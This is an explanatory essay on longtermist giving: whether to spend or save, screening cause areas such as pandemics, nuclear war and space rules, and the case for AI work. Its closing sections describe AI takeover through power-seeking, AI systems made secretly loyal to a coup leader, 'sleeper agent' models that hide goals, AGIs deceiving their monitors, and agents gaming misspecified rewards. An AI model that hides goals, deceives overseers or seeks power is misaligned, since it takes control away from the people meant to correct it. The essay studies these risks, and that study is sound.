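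Mogensen is right about the average, but most of the probability he adds belongs to futures that end soon, so it doesn't make us any more likely to be the most influential people in a long history. It still matters to a funder, because saved money is worthless if humanity dies out before the money is spent. The chance of such a future is a reason to spend now if the spending could prevent the extinction and a long future would follow.

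Toby Ord objected to the prior itself in the discussion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He argued that the prior should fall with time, because extinction or lock-in in one century prevents either from happening in later ones. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n periods a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. After 2,000 centuries of human history, that is about 1 in 2,000. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so if we count lives instead of years, the chance is about 5%. A variant of the rule that Ord prefers gives 2.5%.

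MacAskill replied that the result depends on when the counting starts, such as with the first humans or the first mammals. He added that the rule would have given the first human an even chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew that billions would follow. He also noted that Ord was estimating the chance of a decisive event, while he himself was asking who could do most about one. Ord answered that he would apply the rule only where an early event rules out later ones. He conceded the awkward implication that such an event should almost certainly have happened already.

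Ord's 5% is therefore no more secure than MacAskill's one in 100 million, and neither can be decisive when the choice of prior changes the result by a factor of millions. Ord's more modest claim that early times deserve a higher prior still stands, and MacAskill partly accepts it.

Much of the surprise also comes from how early we live. If 100 billion people have lived so far and 100 trillion are still to come, a random person has about a one in 1,000 chance of being this early. On Ord's figure, a random member of that early group has about a one in 20 chance of being alive today. Someone who accepts that we live this early has therefore already accepted most of the coincidence. A contributor to the same discussion listed the three remaining explanations: we are extremely lucky, we aren't really early (because the future is short or our world is a simulation), or early people have no special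 influence.

In 2019, MacAskill made a separate argument from the possibility that we live in a simulation. Our descendants might run many simulations of the most influential period, and people inside one could do little for the long-run future. Shulman replied that this barely affects the decision whether to act now or save for later. If the real people in that period could influence 10⁶⁰ lives and their descendants simulated them 10⁵⁰ times, nearly all the value of acting well would still come from the case in which we are the real people.

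The base-rate argument also counts against saving. If extraordinary influence is too improbable to believe in, a donor today should be just as doubtful that they can turn $1 into $17,000 for later generations. MacAskill's definition excludes influence through investment, but a person who could reliably multiply money this way would still be extraordinary.

### Only reachable times matter

A donor can't send money to the past, and probably can't send it a million years ahead. In a comment on MacAskill's 2019 version, Greg Lewis pointed out that donors therefore need to compare the present only with times that saved resources might reach, which MacAskill puts at roughly the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts the point but adds that even a small chance of reaching further could have great expected value.

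Restricting the claim to the next ten centuries avoids the astronomical numbers. If each of those centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, the present one has a 10% chance, and ordinary evidence could raise that to 50%. MacAskill still thinks the restricted claim is unlikely, because it is harder to show that we are more influential than people in 2200 than to show that the coming millennium is more influential than the one after it. That was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2020, which didn't single out any particular decade.

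### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that growing knowledge has made each later period more influential. He would rather that a well-educated European in 1600 had passed resources to us than tried to improve the far future directly. Such a person believed in witches and werewolves, knew nothing of the risk from asteroids, and accepted slavery and torture. Even in 1970, nobody had described nuclear winter, and philosophers had hardly begun to study population ethics. Knowledge is still growing, and MacAskill expects future people to know more about how civilisations recover from disasters, how to forecast beyond a few years, and how to treat tiny chances of vast value.

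Shulman disputes part of this history. Alan Turing and other pioneers of computing discussed the dangers of AI, and people were already worried about biological weapons in the early 20th century. A movement looking for extinction risks at the time could have found both and started work on them cheaply. Founding a field does much more good per person than enlarging it by 1% later. A longtermist in 1600 could also have helped build up science. So early donors may know less but have better opportunities, because nobody has taken them yet.

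Mogensen finds deeper problems in the definition of influentialness. MacAskill says that expected value should use our own probabilities. On that approach, the ignorance of people in 1600 doesn't reduce the good they could have done, only the chance that they would have chosen well. To fix this, Mogensen suggests asking what they would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good, and valuing that choice by our own beliefs.

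He sees no similarly easy way to fix the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values through religious institutions as spending. If investment means giving up an immediate payoff for a distant one, then nearly all longtermist work is investment, which leaves no choice between the two.

The past trend also doesn't show whether a donor should save today. Suppose that in 1920 a dollar did one unit of good whether the donor spent or invested it, and that today it does ten units either way. Influentialness has risen tenfold, yet a donor today has no reason to save. Mogensen argues that a donor has to compare spending with investing today, and that MacAskill's history covers only the good done by spending.

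His objection refutes the general conclusion that longtermists should save, but learning more can still be worth the delay. A donor who expects to learn something decisive within a few years still has a good reason to wait. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how long the opportunities will last.

### A shorter horizon

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been comparing two ways of reasoning since 2017. One is to assume that the present is typical and broad trends will continue. The other is to study the mechanisms at work in a particular case, which he thought had led to better predictions about the spread of COVID-19, solar power and AI.

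He admitted that his comparison was informal and that superforecasters mostly didn't share his views. A few successes, picked in hindsight by someone who knows the forecasters, are weak evidence about a whole method of reasoning. The record on AI is stronger evidence, since superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament both underestimated AI progress.

MacAskill also argued that the next five to ten years should be special. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so progress towards AGI should be unusually fast while that growth lasts. This argument favours the coming decade over later centuries, which is the kind of argument that was missing in 2020.

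If AGI brings lock-in or an AI takeover, money saved beyond that point may buy nothing. The case for saving then has to rest on a few years of growth:

| Years of saving at 5% | Growth of the fund | Least good a later dollar must do, relative to a dollar now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3-fold | 78% |
| 10 | 1.6-fold | 61% |
| 20 | 2.7-fold | 38% |
| 50 | 11-fold | 9% |
| 200 | 17,000-fold | 0.006% |

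Over 200 years, growth outweighs almost any decline in opportunities. Over ten years, a moderate decline is enough to cancel it.

A funder who doubts the early date still has to consider the long horizon. If a fund grew 17,000-fold over 200 years and returns didn't diminish, even a 1% chance that the money would still be useful then would make saving 170 times as good as spending now on equally valuable projects. With logarithmic returns, a funder in the earlier example who saw an even chance that the opportunities would disappear before the later date would spend two-thirds now and save a third. A fund that grew so much would surely meet diminishing returns, so dividing the money is more sensible than saving all of it for the longest horizon.

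Some opportunities might remain after AGI arrives. MacAskill expects it to bring at least a century's worth of technological development in a decade, and some of the most important decisions could come during that decade. Money or skills saved for that decade could be worth more than the same resources today.

### A rule for spending, saving and building capacity

For a marginal dollar, these considerations reduce to a product. Saving for a given number of years beats spending now only if

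G × S × W × K > 1

- G is the growth of the money over the period.
- S is the chance that the money survives and that the people in charge still share the donor's aims.
- W is the chance that useful opportunities remain open.
- K is the good a later dollar would do if they do, relative to a dollar now. Better knowledge raises it and a more crowded field lowers it.

Suppose a donor is deciding whether to spend money now or invest it for ten years. At a 5% annual return, the money grows by a factor of 1.63. With a 2% yearly chance of losing the money or control of it, the chance of still having it after ten years is about 0.82. The donor also expects to improve from a 60% to an 80% chance of choosing the right way to spend it, a factor of 1.33. If a well-spent dollar will do 0.6 times as much good in ten years as it does now, the product of all four numbers is 1.06, so saving is slightly better.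 If it will do only 0.5 times as much good, the product is 0.89 and the donor should spend now.

K is the hardest factor to estimate. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. With so little evidence, a donor shouldn't treat products of 1.06 and 0.89 as supporting different decisions. A product near 1 is a reason to divide the money between giving now and saving for later.

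The same rule applies to building capacity, but with a different rate of growth. If $1 spent on training produces $2 worth of useful work three years later, it earns 26% a year, far more than the stock market. The rate will fall as recruits become harder to find, and some of them will leave. Shulman's advice for a longtermist in 1600 was to build a movement until the returns fell below those of financial assets. This also suits a modern funder, as long as the recruits will be ready before the decisions they are meant to influence. For a student, whose main asset is future work, a five-year doctorate is an investment of this kind, but a poor one if the student expects the most important work to be over in four years.

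Donors can also leave the saving to others. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* gives the example of a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people, who could invest it at 7% and have $8.68 trillion a century later. If they would rather spend it sooner, they presumably value the earlier benefit more. This is a good objection to saving on behalf of people who could decide for themselves, but it is weaker for work on the far future, whose beneficiaries can't express a preference. But a research institute can keep a grant in reserve, and may judge better than the donor when to use it.

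Long-term savers can use a vehicle such as Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund or set up a trust. Either can fail, and a funder should decide in advance what would make it change course:

- Value drift has begun if trustees reinterpret the fund's purpose or choose successors who care about something else. How bad this is depends partly on ethics. Someone who expects moral progress may welcome some change, while someone who wants to promote their own values has more reason to spend in their lifetime.
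- Expropriation can come through taxes, lawsuits or rules that force a fund to pay out. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2021 would have required faster spending from donor-advised funds, the accounts in which Americans hold money for later giving. Trammell calculates that when impatient funders provide nearly all the money for a cause, a minimum payout can cost a very patient one almost as much as losing the whole fund.
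- A missed window shows up as good projects closing for lack of money, or as decisions about a technology becoming final while the fund is still waiting. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* adds that a catastrophe might come first, or that the future might be too rich to need the gift.

Spending may be too fast if grants go to weaker and weaker projects, organisations can't find competent staff to hire with the money they have, or new research keeps overturning the reasons for last year's grants. Any of these would lower the value of a dollar spent now and so raise K.

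## Drawing up and screening a list of candidate areas

A donor who decides to spend money now needs a list of areas to compare. One way to draw it up is to work backwards from outcomes that nobody could undo. Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state as a condition that the world, once in it, would on average stay in for an extremely long time. Their clearest example is extinction. An area is promising if the world might soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other, and someone can change the odds of ending up in the better one.

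Another method is to look for rules and technologies that are still easy to change but probably won't stay that way. MacAskill calls this condition plasticity. According to Jakob's *Visualizations of the significance* (2022), MacAskill argues that civilisation as a whole is plastic now and may be much less so later. The wording of space law is a smaller example. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies hold vastly more resources than the Moon. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that a new law or treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and that such a clause would probably meet little opposition today. It would face wealthy opponents once companies own mines on asteroids.

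People also look for new powers that few others are paying attention to. According to Forethought, those who could negotiate rules for space settlement don't discuss them seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. A few people who took the possibility seriously could have unusual influence, unless the experts are right to ignore it.

All three methods produce ideas much faster than anyone can check them. Forethought expects many of its proposals to turn out misguided or even harmful.

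### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill and colleagues devised a way to score what such searches turn up. They take some feature of the world, such as a treaty or the QWERTY keyboard, and an event that changes how long the feature lasts. The value that the event adds is the product of three factors:

- Significance is the average value per year that the feature contributes during the extra time it exists because of the event.
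- Persistence is the total time the feature lasts if the event happens.
- Contingency is the share of that time that is due to the event.

Jakob illustrates the terms with choices facing Oslo. Flu vaccines and snow sculptures both matter for a single winter, but the vaccines are more significant. Stone sculptures are more persistent than snow ones. If the next city council would have commissioned the same stone sculptures anyway, their contingency is low.

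In a worked example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. An event causes it to exist in all four periods, when it would otherwise have existed only in periods 2 and 3. Persistence is therefore 4, and contingency is 1/2, because two of the four periods are due to the event. Significance is the average value over those two periods, (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. The score is 4.5 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, which equals the total value the event adds, 1 + 8.

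The score is easier to get wrong when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a treaty clause passes from 20% to 30%. If it passes, the clause lasts 1,000 years on average and is worth 5 units a year. The campaign raises the expected duration from 200 years to 300, so persistence is 300, contingency is 1/3 and the score is 5 × 300 × 1/3 = 500. Someone who entered 1,000 years as the persistence would ignore the 70% chance that the clause fails and get 1,667, more than three times too much. To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues suggest a version with a separate factor for the probability that the feature exists, which here gives 5 × 1,000 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 500.

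The score measures how much an event is worth but not how much it costs to bring about. It can therefore supply the "scale" part of an estimate of leverage, but a funder still has to work out how much a given sum would change the event's probability.

### Past judgements about what would decide the future

People have long made lists like this, and some of the most confident entries were wrong. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that Britain's industrial greatness would end as cheap coal ran out. Britain's coal use had been growing by about 3.5% a year, and he calculated that another century of such growth would take it to 2.6 billion tons a year, which he correctly concluded was impossible. Output peaked in 1913 at less than 300 million tons, and oil, gas and nuclear power later replaced most of the coal. Jevons had considered petroleum and dismissed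 it as too scarce. The oil industry was only a few years old, so he could hardly have known how much oil there was, but he could have recognized that he was ruling out every substitute on very little evidence.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. The world's population has since more than doubled, and food production per person has risen. Some of the evidence against him was already available. New varieties of wheat had transformed harvests in Mexico, India was bringing in a record crop that year, and Japan's birth rate had halved in about a decade after the war. But he couldn't have known how far these changes would spread, or that the growth rate of the world's population was then at its peak.

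Even without foreseeing the new wheat, people could have doubted that these fears belonged on a list of threats to the far future. A famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted would have been an immense tragedy, but survivors would have rebuilt, and neither he nor Jevons described a state that the world would enter and never leave. The mistaken fear of overpopulation also did harm by helping to justify India's sterilisation campaign of the 1970s, which used widespread coercion and sterilised about eight million people in its worst year.

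In June 1945, a committee of physicists in Chicago led by James Franck told the US government that it could keep its lead in nuclear weapons for only a few years and that an arms race would follow if it used the bomb without warning. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the 1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons. The committee had identified one of the most important subjects of the century before almost anyone else and had direct access to officials, but the government didn't take its advice.

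Three famous cases suggest asking how people would respond to a predicted shortage or danger and, if they failed, how the damage would become permanent. The cases can't be used to estimate a success rate.

### Estimates of extinction risk

For areas that aim to prevent extinction, the most quoted figures come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Hadshar presents the two sets together. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe by 2120, while the tournament's are median forecasts for extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

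- AI: Ord 10%, superforecasters 0.38%, AI specialists 3%.
- Engineered pandemics: Ord 3.3%, superforecasters 0.01%.
- Nuclear war: Ord 0.1%, superforecasters 0.074%.
- Natural pandemics: Ord 0.01%, superforecasters 0.0018%.
- All causes: Ord 1 in 6, superforecasters 1%, specialists 6%.

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the total separately, so the parts don't add up to it. Ord's definition is broader because it includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but that can't easily explain why the estimates for engineered pandemics differ 330-fold when those for nuclear war nearly agree. The gap matters to anyone choosing between these areas, because engineered pandemics are 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war by Ord's figures, while nuclear war is about seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics by the superforecasters'.

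*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists and superforecasters argued over their differences for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

There are several reasons to treat all these numbers cautiously. The organisers' funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the pathogen questions appeared only in a separate survey and got much less thought than the rest. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, but nobody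 had tested this. Another reader noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, so the specialists may have been unusually worried to begin with. The forecasters also stopped updating their answers in October 2022, and the 2025 paper reports the same forecasts.

Extra money shouldn't automatically go to the higher risk. The superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. After the tournament, Hadshar's co-authors at the institute asked them how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, and the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear war. But they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 in the actual world.

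### Screening the areas other than AI

The table applies the same tests to each area. "Crowded" refers to the work that could lead to a lasting effect, which may be a small part of a large field.

| Area | Route to a lasting effect | Is the direction clear? | How crowded? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Preventing extinction | Yes, though people could misuse deflection technology | Few workers, but most of the detection is complete | Finding a large object on course for Earth |
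| Engineered pandemics | Preventing extinction or lasting damage to civilisation | Mostly, though some research could help attackers | Crowded for ordinary outbreaks, much less for the worst ones | Strong evidence that no pathogen could end civilisation |
| Nuclear war | Mainly preventing lasting damage to institutions and values | Yes for avoiding war, less so for particular policies | Governments dominate and private funders are few | Better evidence on how societies would recover |
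| Climate change | Warming that lasts for millennia, and a higher chance of other disasters | Yes | Very | A plausible path to extinction, or a promising technology that others neglect |
| Space settlement rules | Deciding who controls nearly all future resources | Clearer for delay than for any way of sharing | Hardly at all | Good reason to think settlement is centuries away |
| Global institutions | Shaping rules that may become permanent | Often not | Crowded, except for work on institutions after AGI | A reform that helps under very different futures |
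| Moral values and digital minds | Shaping laws and habits before they set | Clearer for research than for particular rights | Few people work on digital minds | Evidence about which systems are conscious |
| Faster economic growth | Mostly bringing progress forward | No | Very | Evidence that growth lowers the total risk of catastrophe |
| AI | Next section | Next section | Next section | Next section |

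Of the candidate areas, asteroid defence has the best evidence but the least left to gain. Greaves and MacAskill's inputs imply a chance of about 1 in 15 billion that an asteroid more than 10 km across will hit in the next century and end humanity. Their figure for pandemics, 1 in 22,000, is nearly 700,000 times as high. Most of the cost of asteroid defence goes to detection, because nobody has to pay for deflection or food stockpiles until a survey finds a threatening asteroid.

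The pandemic estimate is much less secure, because the research behind it used three methods whose results ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill averaged the two lower results and left out the third, whose method had acknowledged flaws. Even with only 10¹⁴ future lives, a risk of 1 in 50 would mean that $100 saved about nine lives, which is about 350 times as many as bednets save and about one-eleventh of their estimate for AI safety. The superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens is well below Ord's figure, but about twice the 1 in 22,000 that Greaves and MacAskill used for all pandemics. A project aimed at the worst outbreaks, such as better protective equipment for essential workers, might also achieve more per dollar than the broad health programme they priced. Engineered pandemics therefore have the strongest case outside AI, although a funder should avoid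 projects that publicise methods of attack.

Nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that by 2100 a nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, about 54 times the chance they gave of one causing extinction. The importance of nuclear war for the far future therefore depends heavily on how the world develops afterwards. Forethought argues that a catastrophe could destroy existing democracies, which might not return, and leave a culture that is less trusting, cooperative and open-minded. On the superforecasters' figures, if a war that killed more than a tenth of humanity without causing extinction reduced the expected value of the future by more than about 2%, such wars would account for most of the expected long-run loss from nuclear war. For engineered pandemics, the threshold is about 1.3%.

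The recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, is some reason to doubt that the damage would last. But both cities belonged to a country that was still functioning and had outside help, and population figures don't show what a global war would do to democracy. Private money may achieve more here than the size of the world's defence budgets suggests, especially now that the MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the field's largest private funders, has withdrawn.

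Climate change can clearly have lasting effects, because some of the carbon dioxide that people emit will stay in the atmosphere for tens of thousands of years. It seems unlikely to cause extinction directly, but it might do so indirectly by making wars more likely. In that case, a funder has to compare cutting emissions with working on war itself. Governments and companies already invest more than a trillion dollars a year in clean energy, so an untargeted donation adds very little. Some technologies, though, have progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that machines captured only 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen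 made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. These technologies may need more support, or they may be harder to improve than people hoped.

Rules for settling space, by contrast, have enormous stakes and almost nobody working on them. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company that seized much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. Forethought expects that, by default, whoever arrives first will keep what they take. It is hard to say what rule would be better. Equal shares for everyone alive would leave out future people and perhaps digital ones, and many people don't want to own a distant star. Delay is easier to defend, since it leaves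 the decision to people who may know more. For example, countries could agree on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. Yet if only some countries obeyed a limit, it might let the others take the resources. A small grant for legal research is therefore easier to justify than a campaign for a particular treaty.

The direction is just as doubtful for global institutions, as the Strong World Government example showed. To avoid making bad rules permanent, Forethought proposes giving new institutions an expiry date, after which members must renew them. Similarly, the countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, set it up under interim agreements and began to negotiate permanent ones five years later, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Voting systems are evidence that early choices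 can last and that established rules can be hard to change. Researchers have known for decades about methods that represent voters better than choosing the candidate with the most votes, but hardly any major institution uses them, because a change would shift power away from those who hold it.

Work on moral values ranges from religious teaching to campaigns for animals, and the dispute over abolition shows how hard it is to tell whether such a campaign changed the far future. The treatment of digital minds is a narrower subject with a clearer deadline. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could copy themselves quickly and live in far more places than humans. People might own them as they now own software, and grow too used to the benefits to stop. If digital minds instead had full political rights, they would soon hold nearly all the votes. Companies may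 train their systems not to ask for rights, so the absence of such requests would prove little, but granting too many rights too early could make an AI takeover more likely. Research and public discussion look more promising than lobbying for a fixed set of rights, since the laws could become hard to change before anyone knows which systems are conscious.

Faster economic growth usually fails on contingency because most of what it brings would have come anyway, as with Edison's light bulb. Growth could matter far more if it changed the chance of catastrophe, but the effect could go either way. If each dangerous invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, making the same inventions sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If the danger builds up with every year that the world has powerful weapons and poor defences, getting through that period twice as fast halves the risk. If growth brings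 new weapons faster than governments can learn to control them, the risk rises. The great benefits of growth for people alive now are a better reason to support it.

### How few options may pass

So only a few of these areas look promising, and some of those only for research. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* argues that people should expect this. It gives three reasons to think that strong longtermism holds for few decisions rather than a wide range of them.

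The probability of a long-run effect usually falls quickly as its size increases. If effects ten times as large are a tenth as likely, every tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the expected value, and the total can become enormous. If they are a hundredth as likely, each increase adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and the largest possibilities hardly matter. Thorstad thinks most actions are like the second case, because even dramatic events tend to have few lasting effects. For example, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing.

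Thorstad also argues that possible benefits and harms often cancel, much as they do when someone helps the old lady across the road. When evidence is weak, he says, people should stay close to a starting view in which the two are equally likely. He cites a formula that shows how much weight a forecast then deserves:

D = 1 / (1 + forecast error variance / prior variance)

The prior variance measures how widely people expected the true value to vary before they saw the forecast. If the error variance is 99 times the prior variance, D is 1/100, and multiplying a forecast of 1,000 lives saved by D gives an estimate of 10. This correction moves well-understood projects up the list. Pandemic defence looked about 670 times as cost-effective as asteroid detection on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. If the asteroid estimate needs no correction, pandemic defence stays ahead when its D is 1/100 but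 falls behind when its D is 1/1,000.

Thorstad's third reason is that people can choose only among options they know about. Beckstead suggested that preventing blindness in children might do most of its good through its long-run effects. Thorstad replies that for almost any particular child, the main expected benefit is that the child can see. Treating some group of seventeen children on exactly the right days might greatly improve the far future, but a donor with $5,000 has no way to find them. Greaves and MacAskill would fund research to discover better options. Thorstad accepts that a few hours' reading can remedy some ignorance, but he has in mind options that no such search would reveal.

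He grants that the case for NASA's asteroid survey may avoid all three problems. Extinction is permanent, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and the US Congress knew of a workable programme when it decided to fund one. He puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, on a low estimate of 10¹³ future lives. But that figure leaves out the rarity of large asteroid strikes, which he says happen about once in 6,000 centuries. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, roughly ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Even in this favourable example, the survey is more cost-effective than bednets only if the future holds more than about 10¹⁴ lives.

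Thorstad is more doubtful about engineered pandemics and AI, where the evidence is thinner, the industries are too large for most donors to influence, and efforts to help can backfire. These are good reasons to discount the estimates, especially for projects that try to redirect a whole industry. They apply less to a project with a specific, testable result, such as equipment that blocks airborne infection, because a funder can check whether it works without forecasting the next thousand years.

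Even if Thorstad is right about most decisions, choosing work by its leverage can still make sense. Suppose that one option in a thousand has long-run effects large enough to outweigh everything else. A set of a dozen options then has about a 1% chance of including one, while a set of 5,000 has about a 99% chance. An official who must pick one of two vaccination schedules is therefore unlikely to have such an option and should usually go by the nearer effects. A foundation that can support any cause is much more likely to have one and needs to find only one, but this helps only if someone can recognise it.

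A short list of candidate areas counts against broad versions of strong longtermism, which hold that the far future is decisive in most decisions, including everyday ones. Their defenders can reply that even buying a cheaper breakfast cereal leaves money to give to the best long-term project. Thorstad answers that this would make the far future decisive for such small choices only if the best projects were astronomically better than everything else, which he doubts. Even if they were, the choice of cereal would matter only because the savings could be donated to those projects.

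## Assessing the case for AI

AI tops most longtermists' lists of candidate areas, but the case for it joins four claims, and any of them could be false:

1. Advanced AI could fix the long-run future, for better or worse.
2. This could happen soon.
3. The outcome is still open.
4. Extra effort can improve it.

Each claim matters only if the ones before it are true, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives 50% to each of the first three gets a one in eight chance that AI work has any special leverage, before considering what a particular grant would achieve. With stakes this large, one in eight may be enough to justify the work, but supporters often sound much more confident.

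### How AI could make something permanent

Past rulers had little control over the distant future because they died, their successors wanted other things, and no institution reliably followed their instructions afterwards. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove these limits. MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's essay on persistence. Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could take four steps:

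1. Align an AGI to the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI could govern directly, or every military and police robot could obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. The robots would also stop anyone from building armed machines with other loyalties.
3. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
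4. Reload the original regularly to check that the AGIs in service, which keep learning, still have the goals they started with.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Copying makes the arrangement very durable. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the AGI replaces lost copies at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in a given year is 1 in 10²⁰. But a single war might destroy every site. If the yearly chance of such a war were 1 in 10,000, the constitution would last 10,000 years on average, however many copies there were.

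The first step requires someone to have worked out how to give an AGI exactly the goal they want. The last step could fail if an old AGI didn't notice that a much more capable successor had learned to deceive it. A ruler could forbid such successors. The problem would also fade if society ever reached what MacAskill calls technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent.

A single country could set up the same system at home and keep its share of power without dominating the world, or two countries could agree to a treaty that all their military and police AIs would enforce. Under a treaty, each country would need to inspect the other's AIs well enough to know their goals, which nobody can do today.

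AI could also preserve values without a written constitution. If Stalin had been able to train an AGI to imitate him closely, copies of it that never aged could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Alternatively, a regime could design its successors to share its values. Most future beings will probably be AI systems with desires chosen by their makers, so a dictator could rule a population that sincerely approved of the regime, and might need no secret police. MacAskill points out that values could be preserved this way in a democracy too. If moral progress depends on new generations questioning their parents' views, people who design their successors to agree with them might end that progress without meaning to.

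Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weak points in his case that this could be the most important century, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the missing detail, but it describes machines that don't exist. It shows how permanent institutions could be possible, but doesn't show that anyone will build them.

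### How a few people could seize power

Dictators still depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* that AI could end this dependence. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to attempt a coup, and that even established democracies are at risk.

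A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to them personally, and have those systems pass the loyalty on to the successors they design. The army might later buy some of those successors. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into other people's robots. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the plotters might need only a fraction of the armed forces.

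Once in power, such a group could use each period of rule to secure a longer one, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. The decisive moment could therefore come years before anyone can build an AGI that enforces a constitution. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start the process, and suggests that the American founders might have done so. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the Constitution will have shaped the far future much as the founders wanted.

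MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Suppose, for example, that the future will be either excellent (worth 1) or worthless (0), with even odds, so the variance is 0.25. Suppose also that one event this century is equally likely to go well, raising the chance of an excellent future to 79%, or badly, lowering it to 21%. Either way, the variance falls to about 0.17, about a third less. A great deal would therefore still depend on what happens in later centuries. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement, and he doesn't derive it from the probabilities of particular events.

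### AI takeover and the dispute over power-seeking

AI takeover doesn't require anyone to want power except the AI systems. The usual argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all seek it. Joe Carlsmith set the argument out in 2021 as six claims about what will happen by 2070, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

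- People will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost: 65%.
- They will have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways: 65%.
- This will grow until humanity has lost all its power: 40%.
- That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

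The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that supporters of the instrumental convergence argument conflate claims of very different strength. Power may help many agents achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, because agents usually have several goals. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that pursues some power need not pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Only this catastrophic kind of power-seeking supports the argument, and Thorstad finds no good case for expecting it.

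One defence starts from misalignment. Developers often reward AI systems for something slightly different from what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for leaving few dry tomatoes in view, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but argues that misalignment need not be dangerous, since a system that overvalues green tea is also misaligned. He also thinks that better models understand instructions too well to make disastrous mistakes of this kind. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

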